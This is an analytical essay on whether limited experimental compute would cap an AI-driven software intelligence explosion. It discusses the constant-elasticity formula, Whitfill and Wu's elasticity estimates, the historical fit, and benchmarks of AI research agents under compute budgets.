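Experiments already use most of the compute that goes into developing AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went into experiments, which here means any training that didn't directly contribute to a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models, are similar.

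A run with a thousandth of the compute costs about a thousandth as much, so researchers try ideas on small models first. But small runs can mislead them. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, learning from human feedback and step-by-step reasoning would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, but they became very important for models the size of GPT-4. AI researchers interviewed in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named compute for large experiments as a possible bottleneck, but were unsure how far many small experiments could replace a few large ones.

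Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion therefore expect AI researchers to speed up progress only for a while. Removing waste from existing experiments would give them a one-time gain. After that, each new improvement would take more experiments than the last, but the chips could still run only a limited number.

### The constant-elasticity formula

Tom Davidson makes this argument precise in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), although he doesn't accept its conclusion. He uses a standard formula from economics:

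Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour and Y is the pace of software progress, all measured relative to today. The weight α says how much compute matters compared with labour, and ρ says how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually express ρ as the elasticity of substitution:

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the two inputs are complements, which means that more of one can't make up for a fixed amount of the other. Suppose compute stays at K = 1, α is 0.5, and a laboratory has unlimited AI researchers. L^ρ then shrinks to zero, which leaves

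Y = 0.5^(1/ρ)

At ρ = −0.2 this is 0.5^(−5) = 32, so progress can become at most 32 times as fast as today. At ρ = −0.4 the limit is only about 5.7 times. With less than unlimited labour, the formula gives these speeds:

| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.1 (σ = 0.91) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4× | 2.8× | 3.0× | 3.2× |
| 1,000 times | 4.9× | 10× | 18× | 32× |
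| 100,000 times | 5.5× | 20× | 66× | 316× |
| Unlimited | 5.7× | 32× | 1,024× | No limit |

The value of −0.4 comes from an estimate, cited by researchers at Epoch AI, that σ is 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that if AI research were similar, a software-only acceleration would fade before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speed between about 2 and 100 times today's.

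Limited compute can hold back an acceleration even when it sets no maximum research speed. At ρ = 0 and α = 0.5, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, so doubling the labour on fixed chips speeds up research by only 41%. In the growth model, progress then accelerates only if r, the returns to software research, is above 2 instead of 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI, all below 2.

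Davidson and Houlden's forecast lowered r only from 4 to 3 to account for this. If they had halved r instead, their final estimate would have been 0.8 rather than 1.2, which implies that progress would slow down. Halving may be too much, because better software can also reduce the compute that experiments need.

### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research itself. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible, then

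ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

When compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, such a company uses 10^σ times as much compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58. At that value, labour can easily replace compute, so limited compute doesn't set a maximum speed for research.

They then tried a different measure of compute. As models grow, researchers may learn less about the largest ones from an experiment of a given size, so progress may depend on how many experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest training run. They measured this by dividing research compute by training compute, and estimated σ at −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

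An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a company gives each researcher 100 times as much of it. Measured in raw compute, the company bought far more of what had become cheap, and σ is 2. Suppose its largest training run also grew 100-fold. An experiment scaled up to match costs ten times as much as before, and each researcher can still run the same number. The company kept buying experiments even as they became much more expensive relative to wages, as if researchers couldn't do without them, so σ is 0.

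Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two results. They consider the data for raw compute somewhat better. But taking training compute into account changed σ completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

The estimate for frontier experiments has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same across all companies and years, although the estimate is supposed to depend on how that number changed. The one-third figure comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, and it is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's development compute that year went into experiments. The two figures may define research differently.

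The other estimate isn't robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 would make labour and compute complements rather than substitutes. The bottleneck would be weak, with a maximum speed of about 300 times today's if α is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

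Laboratories have data that could settle the question, but they would need to publish how much compute they used for experiments each year, what the experiments tested, and how large they were compared with the final training run. Raw compute would be the better measure if researchers kept finding improvements with experiments that were an ever smaller fraction of the largest run, while the number of frontier experiments would be the better measure if useful experiments had to grow along with that run. Cunningham and colleagues also ask laboratories to count researchers separately from other staff and to report how much compute they use to run AI for research, on which they found no data.

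### Does the formula fit the past?

Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by something like eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by only three or four. This difference is hard to reconcile with a strong bottleneck. Suppose ρ is −0.4. If the two inputs are in balance today, compute was so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1%. If they were in balance in 2012, doubling the compute today would speed up progress by only about 1%. Both results are implausible, since researchers achieved a lot with the few chips they had in 2012, and laboratories now spend billions on more chips.

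The formula fits better if ρ is closer to zero. If ρ is −0.1 and the inputs are in balance today, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by about 19%.

This objection counts against the claim that raw compute is a strong bottleneck, but not against the claim that frontier experiments are. Training runs have grown larger along with research compute, so the number of experiments near the frontier can't have risen by anything like eight orders of magnitude.

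Davidson thinks this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. He argues that if frontier experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, at which progress can't outpace the number of experiments. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew over the same years and may have made up for the drop in experiments.

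### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson also doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. The estimates describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times faster. At ρ = −0.4, even unlimited labour can't speed up progress that much, so either the guesses are too high or the factory figure is wrong for AI.

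He argues more directly that clever researchers need less compute. They could stop failing experiments early, design more informative ones and test more ideas on small models. After talking to AI researchers about such savings, he finds it implausible that the maximum speed is below 10 times today's, and somewhat implausible that it is below 30 times. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This range rests on judgement, and a sceptic could disagree about how much waste there is to remove.

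Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train two models of a given ability with the compute that one used to take. But the laboratory will probably use the same gain to build a better frontier model. An experiment that uses 1% of the frontier model's compute will then need as much compute as before, so the laboratory can't run any more of them. The saving helps only if researchers can learn enough from experiments that are small compared with the frontier.

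Chan and colleagues, citing the scaling laws of Kaplan and of Hoffmann, point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs. But those two studies also show that extrapolation can mislead, because Kaplan's rule for balancing model size and data turned out to waste compute in large runs. The winning methods from the NanoGPT speedrun held up better, working almost as well on a model 12 times as large, although frontier models are far larger still.

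Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson as well as researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They think the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but nobody knows whether they must.

### Gains that need larger training runs

Even if AI researchers could test every idea with little compute, they might need more chips to benefit from the ideas that work. In the *Origin* study, most of the software gain came from two changes whose savings grew with the size of the training run. Choosing better experiments would not ease this bottleneck. Ho concludes that existing models of a software intelligence explosion overstate the contribution of research effort.

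Better data, such as better practice tasks for models to learn from, might get around the need for more chips. Ho suspects that new methods with large gains on fixed hardware are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. That is a reasonable guess about human researchers, but a much larger AI workforce could search more widely.

The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year. Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at roughly 15%.

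### Tests of the bottleneck

Researchers could measure the bottleneck directly by giving some teams less compute than others. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ, and Ho also suggests studying what happens to software progress when researchers run short of compute. A trial would have to vary both the number of researchers and their compute, because the two possibilities predict opposite patterns. With α = 0.5, the formula gives these gains from having ten times as many researchers:

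| Compute | If labour and compute are complements (ρ = −0.4) | If labour can replace compute (σ = 2.58) |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 2.4× | 4.6× |
| Ten times the budget | 4.1× | 2.2× |

Extra researchers help a team with more compute the most if compute is a bottleneck, and a team with less compute the most if labour can replace it. But a trial with small models can't show whether the results hold for frontier models, and only a few companies have enough chips to run a trial with them.

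The closest published tests used AI agents instead of human teams. In one part of *MLS-Bench* (2026), five agents tried to improve how language models learn from text. Normally, each agent could fully train a 345-million-parameter model three times. In this test, each could divide the compute for the first two runs among experiments of any size. The agents generally did worse, even though smaller experiments should have let them try more ideas. They were poor at choosing informative experiments, the skill Davidson expects to save compute. Newer or more capable systems may be better at it.

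*RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten agents up to 1,000 GPU-hours each to train a model. The hours they used had almost no correlation with their models' benchmark scores (−0.01). Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 hours, yet people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000. Skill mattered more than compute here, but the agents differed in ability and chose how many hours to use, so the result doesn't show how any of them would have done with more or less compute.

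*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same agent with the same model and found the opposite pattern. Runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. This doesn't prove that the compute caused the better scores either, because an agent whose search is going well may keep going.

METR (2026) tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun and summarised the results as an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than the agents. The preliminary figure is between $0 and $3,000. It combines the costs of AI, experiments and human labour, so it doesn't separate a shortage of compute from a shortage of good ideas.

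To separate them, researchers have to set the budget themselves. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, charges each agent for generating data, training models and testing them, and stops all paid work when the money runs out, even in the middle of a training run. Researchers can therefore give the same agent the same task with different budgets and measure how much the extra compute helps.
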